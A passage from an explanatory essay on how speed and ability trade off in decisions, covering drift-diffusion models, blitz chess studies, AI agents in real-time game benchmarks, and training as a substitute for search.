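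This result depends on treating Elo as the natural measure of output. Elo ratings are logarithmic, because every 400 points of difference between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. At 70 points per doubling of computation, that ratio grows as computation to the power of about 0.58. If the rate of progress in machine design followed this ratio instead of the rating, intelligence would grow roughly as time to the power of 2.4. That is still slower than exponential growth, but a tenfold increase in time would multiply intelligence by about 250, compared with somewhat more than 10 under Felten's formula.

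We cannot tell from chess data which measure fits machine design, and even in chess the gain per doubling is not constant. Felten finds chess-like diminishing returns very plausible but writes that nobody can know for sure. He uses the possibility to rebut I. J. Good's claim that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. It is enough for that, but it does not show that machines would stay close to human ability. Even T log T has no upper limit, and as Branwen points out, an AI that stopped improving well above the human level would still matter.

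## What do human decisions show about speed, accuracy and ability?

Chess engines and language models show how much one system gains from extra time. Psychologists have compared people of different ability who answer the same questions. In one common experiment, a person watches dots on a screen. Some dots move at random, while the rest move together to the left or right, and the person has to say which way the second group is moving. Watching for longer makes the answer more accurate, because the random movements average out.

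### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

The standard account of such choices is the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that the brain keeps a running total of the evidence for one answer minus the evidence for the other, and that the person answers when the total reaches a threshold in either direction. The total x starts at 0, and in each short interval dt it changes by

A dt + c dW.

Here A is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, and c dW is random noise of strength c. The person answers correctly if x reaches z first and wrongly if it reaches −z first.

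Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the average error rate and decision time that follow:

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

decision time = (z/A) · tanh(Az/c²),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A higher threshold means fewer errors and slower choices. With A and c both equal to 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives 27 per cent errors and an average decision time of 0.23 seconds. Doubling the threshold cuts errors to 12 per cent but takes 0.76 seconds, and doubling it again cuts them to 2 per cent but takes 1.93 seconds.

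Statisticians developed the same procedure during the Second World War to decide when to stop collecting data. No other procedure with the same error rates needs less evidence on average. Someone who decides this way can become more accurate by waiting for more evidence, but can become both faster and more accurate only by getting better evidence each second.

If the experimenter demands an answer at time T, the person should pick the answer the total favours at that moment. The chance of being right is then Φ(√(ãT)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ã = (A/c)² is the squared signal-to-noise ratio. Only the product ãT matters, so a difference in ã is purely a difference in speed, and someone with ten times the ratio does as well in one second as someone else in ten. Someone with a ratio of 10 per second leads someone with a ratio of 1 by 16 percentage points after one second,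 by 22 after a tenth of a second and by 8 after a hundredth. As on the exponential quality curve, the faster thinker's lead grows and then shrinks as the deadline gets tighter.

In this basic version, errors fall towards zero if the person has enough time. An extended version lets the drift rate vary from question to question. On some questions it is negative, so the evidence favours the wrong answer and thinking for longer makes that answer more likely. Someone whose average drift rate is twice its standard deviation will get at least 2.3 per cent of questions wrong however long they think. If the average equals the standard deviation, the minimum is 16 per cent. People can therefore differ in the highest accuracy they can reach as well as in their speed.

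### The best number of correct answers per second

In many experiments a new question follows each answer, so slow decisions leave time for fewer questions. Each trial also includes time that the person cannot spend deciding, such as the time it takes to press a button and the wait for the next question. If this unavoidable delay is D seconds and errors carry no extra penalty, the number of correct answers per second is

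(1 − error rate) / (decision time + D).

Bogacz and colleagues show that exactly one threshold maximises this rate. Writing θ for z/A, it satisfies

e^(2ãθ) − 1 = 2ã(D − θ).

With a delay of 2 seconds, the best threshold gives these results:

| Squared signal-to-noise ratio per second | Average decision time | Correct answers | Correct answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 seconds | 79% | 0.33 |
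| 10 | 0.17 seconds | 97% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.03 seconds | 99.7% | 0.49 |

The first tenfold improvement adds 0.12 correct answers per second and the second adds only 0.04. Nobody can exceed 0.50, because even someone who answered instantly and never made a mistake would have to wait 2 seconds between questions. Halving that delay would raise the rate in the middle row from 0.45 to 0.84, so at that point shortening the delay helps far more than better thinking.

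The task also limits how badly anyone can do, because guessing immediately gives 0.25 correct answers per second. The best possible performer only doubles that rate. The returns to ability are small here partly because there are only two answers to choose from.

When the delay is shorter, each second spent thinking about one question could be used to answer more of the others. With a delay of 20 seconds, someone with a ratio of 10 gets 10 per cent more correct answers per second than someone with a ratio of 1. The lead is 35 per cent with a delay of 2 seconds and 27 per cent with 0.2 seconds.

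The best decision time also rises and then falls as ability improves. With a 2-second delay, it is 0.09 seconds at a ratio of 0.1, 0.37 seconds at a ratio of 1 and 0.17 seconds at a ratio of 10. A person should guess and move on when the evidence is nearly useless, and needs only a moment when it is very clear. The best time is longest in between, at an error rate of about 18 per cent. Bogacz and colleagues report a similar pattern when each second of thinking carries a fixed penalty. An abler person should therefore spend longer than others on a question so hard that most people can do little better than guess, but less time on an easy one.

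People do not always maximise their rate of correct answers. Bogacz and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up some reward to be more accurate, even when told to maximise reward. But the formulas show how an ideal decision-maker with a given quality of evidence would perform.

### Do more intelligent people think faster?

Ability corresponds most naturally to the drift rate. Psychologists who fit the model to people's answers have generally found higher drift rates in people with higher intelligence scores. A response time on its own is harder to interpret, because a quick answer can come from clear evidence, a low threshold or a fast hand movement.

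On simple tasks, people with higher intelligence test scores tend to respond faster. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, cite a meta-analysis of 172 studies and more than 53,000 people that found a strong link between speed and intelligence. They also note that training people to respond faster does not improve their performance on other tests, which is evidence against the idea that speed makes people intelligent.

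Schirner and colleagues' own results show that the link between ability and speed reverses on hard problems. They analysed 1,176 young adults who had taken an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles, arranged from easy to hard. People who solved more puzzles took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72 between the number solved and the median time. Part of this correlation could be an artefact, because the test ended after five wrong answers in a row, so only the better solvers reached the hardest and slowest puzzles. The researchers therefore compared times on each puzzle separately, and found that people with higher scores were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the remaining sixteen.

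Lucky guesses may explain some of the remaining difference. The comparison used only correct answers, and a person who cannot solve a hard puzzle may get it right only by guessing, which is quick. But the drift-diffusion model would also predict the reversal if thinking has some drawback for the person, because further thought on a hard puzzle is then worthwhile only for someone making progress.

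Schirner and colleagues propose a mechanism in the brain. They simulated the brain networks of 650 of the participants and connected each to a simulated decision-making circuit. When activity in different regions was less synchronised, the circuit decided sooner and made more mistakes. Simulations based on people with higher puzzle scores tended to decide more slowly and more accurately, but the evidence for accuracy was weaker. The researchers tried 90 pairs of brain regions as the connection to the circuit, and puzzle scores correlated significantly with decision time for 57 pairs but with accuracy for only 19.

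These results suggest that more intelligent people need time to gain some of their advantage. A strict time limit on the hard puzzles would cut into the extra time the best solvers take, and could bring their scores closer to everyone else's. On the easy puzzles, they would still be faster. The study did not test a time limit, so it cannot show how large either effect would be.

### Slow chess and blitz

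Chess players compete at very different speeds, so their results show directly whether players keep their skill under time pressure. In blitz, each player typically has five minutes for the whole game, an average of 7.5 seconds per move according to innovations-report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied three samples of blitz tournaments, in which players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Most of what distinguishes strong players from weak ones therefore still shows in very fast games.

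Burns took this as evidence that much of chess skill comes from fast processes, such as recognising familiar patterns, because blitz leaves little time to calculate possible moves. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes that blitz leaves too little time and argues that stronger players also calculate more accurately. If so, blitz doesn't separate recognition from calculation, and part of the stronger players' advantage may come from calculating well in a few seconds.

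van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, seem to point the other way. They compared games at different speeds on an online chess server and in world championship matches. In both cases, differences in skill predicted the results less well as the time available got shorter. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

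Two studies of individual chess moves add to the apparent conflict. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) examined blunders in online games with three minutes per player. In comparable positions, having more time left reduced the blunder rate by a larger proportion for higher-rated players than for lower-rated ones. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) found that weaker players gained more from extra time in a common position where deep search finds a much better move than a quick look does. Weaker players' moves improved greatly in slower games, while stronger players already chose well in the fastest ones.

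| Study | What it measured | Effect of less time on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Burns | Correlation between blitz performance and rating | Ranking mostly preserved, with some equalising |
| van Harreveld and colleagues | How well skill predicts results | Narrows |
| *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* | Proportional change in blunder rate | Narrows |
| Kuperwajs and colleagues | Quality of moves in one hard position | Widens |

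The first two findings are compatible because a correlation measures whether the same players come out ahead, not by how much. If blitz halved every difference in rating, slow and blitz ratings would be perfectly correlated, but a 200-point lead would shrink to 100 and the stronger player's expected score would fall from 0.76 to 0.64. Burns expected time pressure to narrow the gaps between players and found that it did, though less among stronger players.

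Slow ratings would predict blitz results somewhat less well even if faster play didn't equalise players. Suppose slow and blitz ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, because the two kinds of chess reward slightly different skills. A player who is 200 points ahead in slow chess would then be, on average, only 180 points ahead in blitz. There is some evidence that the skills differ. In *Science of Chess*, Balas found that on the chess site Lichess, ratings in the two fastest formats varied together, while ratings in the slowest formats varied together with puzzle ratings. Balas calls the analysis quick and dirty, and it doesn't show how much the skills differ.

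Blunders may explain why skill predicts results less well in fast games. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*, a Go player who posts as ez4u reports that van Harreveld and colleagues found blunders become more frequent in blitz. Weak players blunder often at any speed, so the increase is relatively larger for strong players.

The same reasoning can reconcile the two studies of moves, because having less time can widen the gap in average move quality while making the result of the game harder to predict. Suppose a strong player blunders on 1 per cent of moves with plenty of time and 5 per cent with little time, while a weaker player blunders on 5 per cent and 10 per cent. Less time widens the gap from 4 percentage points to 5, but the weaker player now blunders only twice as often as the stronger one, instead of five times as often. Over 40 moves each, counting ties as half, the chance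 that the stronger player makes fewer blunders falls from 85 to 80 per cent.

The effect of a time limit also depends on the position. Strong players may immediately find a move that takes weaker players a minute, so a time limit hurts only the weaker players. In a harder position, perhaps only strong players can find the right move, and even they need time, so a time limit removes their advantage. Kuperwajs and colleagues studied one position where deep search was valuable and one where it was not, so they cannot show which case is more common. Players also chose how fast to play, so those who played slow games may have differed in other ways from those who played fast ones.

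Taken together, the chess results show that the gap in results between stronger and weaker players narrows moderately in faster games but does not generally reverse. A player with a large rating advantage remains the favourite in blitz.

### Thinking longer where it helps

A skilled player can also gain by choosing when to think. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this with 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games on Lichess. For each position, they had Stockfish choose a move after searching one half-move ahead and again after searching 15 half-moves ahead. They measured the benefit of thinking by how much the deeper search's move raised the chance of winning, ignoring the clock. If both searches chose the same move, the benefit was zero.

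At all 11 speeds, players spent longer on positions where this benefit was greater. In games with ten minutes per player, they thought about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games the difference was about 0.67 seconds, so it shrank in proportion to the time available.

Players cannot know beforehand whether thinking will change their move, so Russek and colleagues also calculated the expected benefit of thinking. It was high when several moves looked similarly good and their real values were uncertain. This measure predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Even when the deep search confirmed the first choice, players thought for longer if the search could easily have found a better move, which is what they should do if they follow the value of computation.

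The team also measured how much using up time lowered a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players won from similar positions with more or less time left. The loss from each extra second of thought was greater when a player had already spent a long time on the move or had little time left. A player who responded perfectly to these losses would think longer about moves where thinking had a greater benefit, but the extra time would be less than proportional to the extra benefit. Real players showed the same pattern. Other explanations are possible, because people often take longer over difficult choices for reasons unrelated to the clock.

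Players were far from perfect in other respects. The calculated policy speeds up steadily as the clock runs down, but real players were slowest in the middle of their available time and faster at the start and end. Some of the fast early play is probably sensible, because players often choose their opening moves before the game.

The link between thinking time and benefit was modestly stronger among higher-rated players at every speed. This difference might have arisen because Stockfish's quick choices resemble those of strong players, so Russek and colleagues repeated the analysis with a program trained to imitate lower-rated players. They found the same pattern.

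Strong players therefore seem to have a small additional advantage in how they divide their time. The study did not estimate how many games they win because of this skill, which may account for only a small part of the difference between strong and weak players.

Thinking longer does not always improve play. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment with a simpler board game in which players with more time per move planned further ahead but did not play measurably better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

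### Larger differences in ability

Chess skill is a poor measure of intelligence. In a meta-analysis, Burgoyne, Sala and their co-authors (2016) found an average correlation of only 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. That correlation accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance, so most differences between players come from other factors, including practice. The blitz results are therefore good evidence about how time pressure affects expertise, but much weaker evidence about how it affects general intelligence.

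Even as evidence about expertise, these results are limited because they come mostly from players who are fairly close in strength. Narrowing the gap may matter between close rivals but make little difference when the gap is large. If blitz halved every rating difference, a player with a 1,000-point lead in slow chess would still have an expected score of about 0.95, down from 0.997. Time pressure would have to remove nearly all of that lead to make the contest even. Games between humans cannot show whether much larger gaps would narrow by the same proportion, so a match in which a chess engine gives a strong human a handicap is a better test.

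People also share much the same biological limits. They need a few tenths of a second to see something and react, and nobody thinks a thousand times as fast as anyone else. A machine might differ from people in both its unavoidable delay and its drift rate. It could gain a great deal by reacting sooner, even on a task where further improvements in thinking would barely help.

The low ceiling in the dots experiment is just as specific to its setting. When guessing earns half the possible reward, no level of intelligence can more than double the guesser's reward. With thirty equally likely options and only one right answer, a guesser succeeds once in thirty attempts, and a perfect performer working at the same pace does thirty times as well. The possible advantage is larger still when an abler agent can find an option that nobody else has considered, which the drift-diffusion model does not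 allow for.

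## How do AI agents fare when the world does not wait for them?

People differ little in how fast they can react, but some AI models take dozens of times as long as others to choose an action. Many tests of AI agents hide this difference because the environment pauses while the model thinks. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, can pause a game during each response so that a slow model does not face a harder position than a fast one. Pausing makes sense for comparing the quality of decisions, but it leaves out the effects of delay. Several recent experiments keep the game running instead.

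### Counting time in tokens

If a game runs in real time, the result depends on the computers and network that serve the model as well as on the model itself. Some researchers therefore measure time in tokens. The environment moves on each time the model has generated a set number of tokens. If the agent has not acted by then, a default action takes effect, such as continuing in the same direction. Fewer tokens per step mean more time pressure.

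Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, checked this substitute against measured running time. On DeepSeek's own service, time increased almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens, at about 0.047 seconds per token, or 21 tokens per second. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, use 64 tokens per second as a realistic rate. At the slower rate, a step of 4,000 tokens takes about three minutes and a step of 50 tokens takes 2.4 seconds. At the faster rate, the same steps take about one minute and 0.8 seconds.

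### Planning, reacting and doing both

Wen and colleagues built three games. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. One agent, the planner, used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and then produces a series of actions. Another, the quick responder, used DeepSeek-V3, which chooses one action per step with little reasoning. A third, AgileThinker, ran both models in parallel.

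On games of medium difficulty, they obtained these average scores, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved:

| Tokens per step | Planner | Quick responder | Both in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planner, which reasons more deeply, outperforms the quick responder at 16,000 tokens per step but falls behind it at 8,000. The position had changed by the time the planner acted, so its plans no longer fit, even though its reasoning was no worse. In one game of Snake, it planned a route from where the snake had been when it started thinking, then followed that route into a wall.

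The decline can be very steep. In Snake, the planner's score fell from 0.96 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.40 with 16,000 and 0.03 with 8,000. At the tightest of these limits, an agent that reasoned equally well but four times as fast would therefore have raised its score from near zero to near the maximum.

The quick responder, by contrast, planned too little. With 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, because it went for immediate rewards and walked into traps that looking a few steps ahead would have revealed.

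AgileThinker kept a score of 0.50 on the hard games. Its planning model reasons continuously, and its quick model reads that unfinished reasoning and chooses an action at the end of every step. The quick model is also given the current position, so it can ignore outdated parts of the plan. The extra computation from running two models was not the main reason for the improvement. When the two models had to take turns and share one model's supply of tokens, the average score at 8,000 tokens per step fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

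The parallel design did not always help. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on hard games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. With 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.39, while the quick responder alone averaged 0.42. The games were also extremely slow by human standards, with six minutes for each move when the team ran them in ordinary time.

*Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that lets a single model, without retraining, write its response while it is still thinking. If the thinking falls behind, the model pauses the response until the next step of reasoning is ready.

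### When a weaker, faster model wins

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, long reasoning caused the delay. Larger models can also cause delay, as they did when Kang and colleagues tested language models in simulated trading and *Street Fighter*. They used models from one family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and sped them up by doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision, which makes the answers worse.

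The best balance between speed and precision was very different in the two tasks. In simulated share trading, the largest model did best, gaining 26.5 per cent in a day at reduced precision, when it took 713 milliseconds per decision. At full precision it took 1,302 milliseconds and gained 17.2 per cent. The model with 7 billion parameters took as little as 386 milliseconds but lost money, and it lost more when it was faster. Greater speed let it trade at better prices, but its trades were already bad, and reducing its precision made its decisions worse.

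In *Street Fighter*, the best model had only 3 billion parameters and took 195 milliseconds to respond. It outranked a 7-billion-parameter model that took 354 milliseconds. Kang and colleagues explain that the game's strategy is fairly simple, so a small model can often choose a good enough move, and the larger model's better choices did not make up for the extra delay. But the smallest and fastest model also did badly. A move in the game takes about 200 milliseconds, so that model's extra speed was useless and did not make up for its lower ability.

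The best range of response times can also be very narrow. When the team sped up the 3-billion-parameter model to answer in 200 milliseconds, it won 80 per cent of its matches against the full-precision version, but when they sped it up further to 178 milliseconds, it won only 12.5 per cent.

The *Street Fighter* result is more informative than the trading result. The trading simulation used one day of prices for two companies and gave faster agents better prices according to a fixed formula. It therefore assumed how much speed is worth, and its profits are weak evidence about real markets.

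More recent models show a larger reversal. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds per response, while Jev, which scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing text, took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each response, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

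This comparison is an extreme case, because nineteen seconds is far too slow for a game in which Mario can run into an enemy within a second. Ability still mattered among models that could keep up. Pan and colleagues tested ten models that answered in under a second. The fastest, with 4 billion parameters, took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.4. The two best, with 27 billion parameters each, took 0.65 and 0.82 seconds and scored 16.3 and 16.6.

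### Training under time pressure

Models usually learn to reason on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where nothing happens until they answer, so their training has not rewarded them for knowing when to stop thinking and act. If that is why they do badly in games that continue while they think, further training could help without making them any faster.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model playing Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game. They trained the model in games that kept running while it reasoned, and showed it each new position as it arose, even in the middle of a thought. They began with 1,600 tokens per step and gradually increased the time pressure.

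On the kinds of task it had trained on, their agent lost 18 per cent of its reward when the interval shrank from 400 tokens per step to 50. The nearest rival, which had learned to finish each piece of reasoning within a single interval, lost 43 per cent. A version trained only in games that waited for it lost at least 97 per cent. On a new kind of task, their agent lost 31 per cent and the nearest rival 54 per cent.

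The causes of failure show what the training changed. On the new Frogger task at 50 tokens per step, the games ended as follows:

| How the model was trained | Hit while still thinking | Made a fatal move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| In games that waited | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on each thought | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| In running games, with all three changes | 19% | 12% | 69% |

A car always hit the model from the games that waited before it could make a fatal move. The fixed limit eliminated those collisions but did not let the model think enough to choose well. Schneider and colleagues' agent could keep thinking for several intervals when it was safe and act quickly when it was not. Metareasoning is supposed to make this choice, and the agent made it well without separately calculating the value of each computation.

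All these versions started from the same model and took the same time to produce each token, so most of the 97 per cent loss came from how the model had learned to think rather than from its speed. In Snake, training in games that kept running while the model thought was enough to raise the reward at 50 tokens per step from 0.02 to 0.55. Showing the model new positions as they arose brought it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the time pressure brought it to 0.85.

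Reasoning remained useful even under the greatest time pressure. Schneider and colleagues also trained a version that acted without reasoning, so delay hardly affected it. Both versions that had learned to reason under time pressure did at least as well as the non-reasoning version at every interval, and considerably better on average.

The parallel design did much worse here than in Wen and colleagues' games. It lost 60 per cent of its reward on familiar tasks and fell well behind the agents that had learned under time pressure. One likely reason is that the intervals were ten to several hundred times shorter. Another is that its planning model had trained only in games that paused until the agent acted.

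These results come from one small model and two simple games with a handful of possible actions. The test also used the same time pressure as the end of training, so the agent did not face an unfamiliar pace. Gradually speeding up the environment is easy in a simulation but not in the physical world. Training can remove most of the loss in such a setting, but it may not do so for the largest models or for harder tasks.

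### Current frontier models

The best test of how much speed matters to a frontier model is *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), which varies the speed of 100 small games and keeps everything else the same. In one game, the model types a code on a keyboard whose keys drift around the screen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, passed 9 per cent of the games at their natural speed, 17 per cent when they ran four times slower, 48 per cent at sixteen times slower and 57 per cent at sixty-four times slower. It passed 75 per cent when the games paused for each response.

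Slowing the game has almost the same effect as speeding up the model, so these figures show the returns to speed. The first two doublings added about 4 percentage points each, the next two about 15 each and the last two about 5 each. Returns increased and then diminished, as they do for an agent that starts out barely fast enough to benefit from thinking.

More reasoning helped only when there was time for it. At natural speed, Astra passed 8 per cent of the games on its lowest reasoning setting and 9 per cent on its highest. The gap grew to 15 points when the games ran sixty-four times slower and 17 points when they paused.

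The gap between models also shrank, though mainly because they failed almost all the live games. On versions that did not require quick reactions, Astra passed 66 per cent and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed 17 per cent. On the live versions, they passed 9 and 1 per cent. The games can be passed at natural speed. One author, who had not seen them before, passed 9 of 20 chosen at random and averaged 2.2 minutes per game.

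Aggarwal and Welleck deliberately chose tasks that punish delay. Tang and colleagues used a broader mixture of 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction or booking a seat before someone else takes it. They recorded how long each model took per decision in ordinary time and how many tasks it completed, averaged over three runs:

| Model and reasoning effort | Seconds per decision | Tasks completed |
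|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 4.0 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 2.7 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 6.5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 3.7 | 15% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, low | 1.6 | 15% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 1.1 | 9% |
| Kimi K3, high | 7.2 | 7% |

The two fastest models in the table are built for quick responses, but Astra completed about three times as many tasks as the better of them. Claude Opus 5 took slightly less time per decision than Astra and completed about a third as many tasks. On these tasks, Astra's greater ability outweighed a few seconds of delay.

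Time still limited every model's results. Tang and colleagues ran some of the models under three different clocks. Claude Opus 5 completed these shares of the tasks:

| Clock | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during each response | 62% | 70% |
| 64 tokens per second | 44% | 30% |
| Ordinary time | 18% | 14% |

With high effort, Opus lost 40 percentage points when its tokens took time, and another 16 when it ran at its actual speed. Faster hardware could recover much of the second loss. High effort raised its score when thinking took no time but lowered it on the token clock. This pattern did not hold for every model, as Kimi K3 rose from 24 to 36 per cent on the same clock when it reasoned more. At actual speed, Opus's results at the two effort settings differed by only two tasks out of 50, which could be chance.

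Some of the failures looked like poor metareasoning. Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify 2,326 failed attempts by their main cause. It attributed 19 per cent to thinking for too long, and another 13 per cent to acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted. In the board game Gomoku, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds for each move, then spent 12.5 seconds on its first, repeatedly checking the same coordinates. Schneider and colleagues' training reduced similar mistakes.

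The team also gave the tasks to 27 people. In the games, people succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the best agent 32 per cent. People acted about once every 0.9 seconds, while the agents took between 3 and 11 seconds per action. But on the web tasks, Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and people 7 per cent, even though people could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. Tang and colleagues suggest that the agents knew more about such tasks and understood the detailed rules faster. An agent that acts more slowly than a person can therefore still reason faster when the task involves a lot of reading.

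An agent can sometimes act to reduce the time pressure it faces. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four frontier models tried to drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. The car kept following each command while the model thought about the next one, but the model could also stop the car, and its score depended on distance first and time second. Only Astra finished, on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. That is an average of about 0.45 metres per second, less than the lowest speed it could request, so the car must have stood still for part of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45 per cent of the way, and the other two did not get past the first corner.

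Deliberation slows an agent down but doesn't make it fail if the agent can stop while it thinks, as a slow driver can in an empty car park but not in the middle of a motorway.

### Getting around the delay

Aggarwal and Welleck also let the models write and run code during their games. Astra used code to handle the urgent part of the task. In the game with the drifting keys, it wrote a script that found each key on the screen and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Its pass rate across all 100 games rose from 9 to 31 per cent.

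The strongest agent gained most from being able to write code. Astra at its highest effort went from 9 to 31 per cent, compared with 8 to 14 per cent at its lowest effort and 1 to 5 per cent for Luna. The gap between Luna and Astra at its highest effort therefore grew from 8 points to 26, and Astra's gain from more reasoning effort grew from 1 point to 17. Time pressure had made these agents look almost equally bad, but the stronger one regained much of its advantage once it could write a program that acted faster than it could.

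Code did not remove all of the disadvantage, since Astra passed 75 per cent of the games when they paused. A script also works only if the agent can anticipate what it will have to do. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 could write a good program for Freeway, where a simple search finds a safe path. With 8,000 tokens per step, the program scored 0.70, compared with 0.23 for ordinary planning. In Overcooked, its programs used only part of the information about the situation. One left its character idle with an onion when all the pots were full, instead of making the character put the onion down and serve the soup that was ready.

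Pan and colleagues had the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, help the fast one, Jev, between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote short instructions for it. After two rounds of this, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, and it improved in all six kinds of game without consulting the slower model during play. The same instructions raised another fast model's score from 12.2 to 25.1.

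When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions only from records of Jev's failures, Jev did not improve, but one round in which both models could also try out the corrections raised its score to 19.4. This method requires that the agents can save and restart their environment, which is possible in a game but not on a real road.

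## Can the thinking be done beforehand, or by many copies at once?

GPT-6.1-sol was too slow to play live games well, but it could still improve Jev's play by writing instructions between games. Similarly, an agent can avoid much of the delay from deliberation by training, practising or storing plans in advance. It can also divide the work among many copies of itself, so that the same amount of thinking takes less time.

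### When preparation pays

If preparing once takes time worth K and saves time worth k on each later decision, it is worthwhile when the agent makes more than K/k such decisions. An airline that spends 100 hours writing a checklist, which then saves two minutes per use, breaks even after 3,000 uses if every minute is worth the same. But a minute in an emergency is worth far more than a minute at a desk. If it is worth 100 times as much, the airline breaks even after 30 uses.

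Every human pilot has to train separately, but a developer can copy a trained network at almost no cost. The developer therefore spends K once, and every copy's decisions count towards the break-even point.

Preparation helps less when later situations differ from the expected ones. Suppose a stored response fits with probability p, and using it gains k if it fits and does harm m if it doesn't. The average gain per decision is then pk − (1 − p)m. If k is 10 and m is 50, preparation does net good only if the response fits more than five times in six. The checklist on Flight 1549 fit poorly because it was written for a failure at a much greater height. An agent that notices a bad fit can avoid the harm by deliberating instead, but it must then do so under time pressure.

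### Training in place of search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in the two-player board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method, in which a network learns by playing against itself and uses search to improve its choice of moves. Once trained, a network can play with a lot of search or very little. On a 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search per move, until there was no search left to replace.

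One search takes far less computation than a training run, because it deals only with the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that may arise. Whether the exchange saves computation therefore depends on how many moves the network then plays. If the original training takes T units of computation and each search takes s, ten times as much training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so the savings exceed the added training after about 9.6 × T/s moves. If the original training used as much computation as a million searches, that is 9.6 million moves. If computation at the moment of choice is also worth 100 times as much as computation beforehand, the number falls to 96,000.

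If the exchange rate between training and search were the same at every scale, total computation would be lowest when training used about 1.2 times as much as all the later searches combined. An agent under time pressure should move even more of its computation into training. Schneider and colleagues did something similar when they trained a language model for games that continued while it was computing its next move.

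The exchange rate comes from one simple game, in which the best networks played almost perfectly. Jones also found that each additional row and column multiplied the computation needed to prepare for perfect play by about seven.

### Chess without search

A learned response can replace a great deal of search even in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from human games, for 50 milliseconds per move. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict these evaluations. The network rates each legal move and picks the best, without examining the possible replies.

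The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data.

Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that programs play on in lost positions where people resign. Ratings from the two groups of opponents may also not be comparable. In a tournament among programs, the version of Stockfish that had produced the training data was rated 412 points above the network, which means the network would score about 9 points in 100 games against it.

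The same tournament included two other networks, from AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search:

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Leela without search was almost as strong as AlphaZero with it, so a better learned response made up for nearly all of the strength that search gave AlphaZero. But search added almost as much to Leela (440 points) as to AlphaZero (478 points), so better preparation had not made thinking during the game much less useful.

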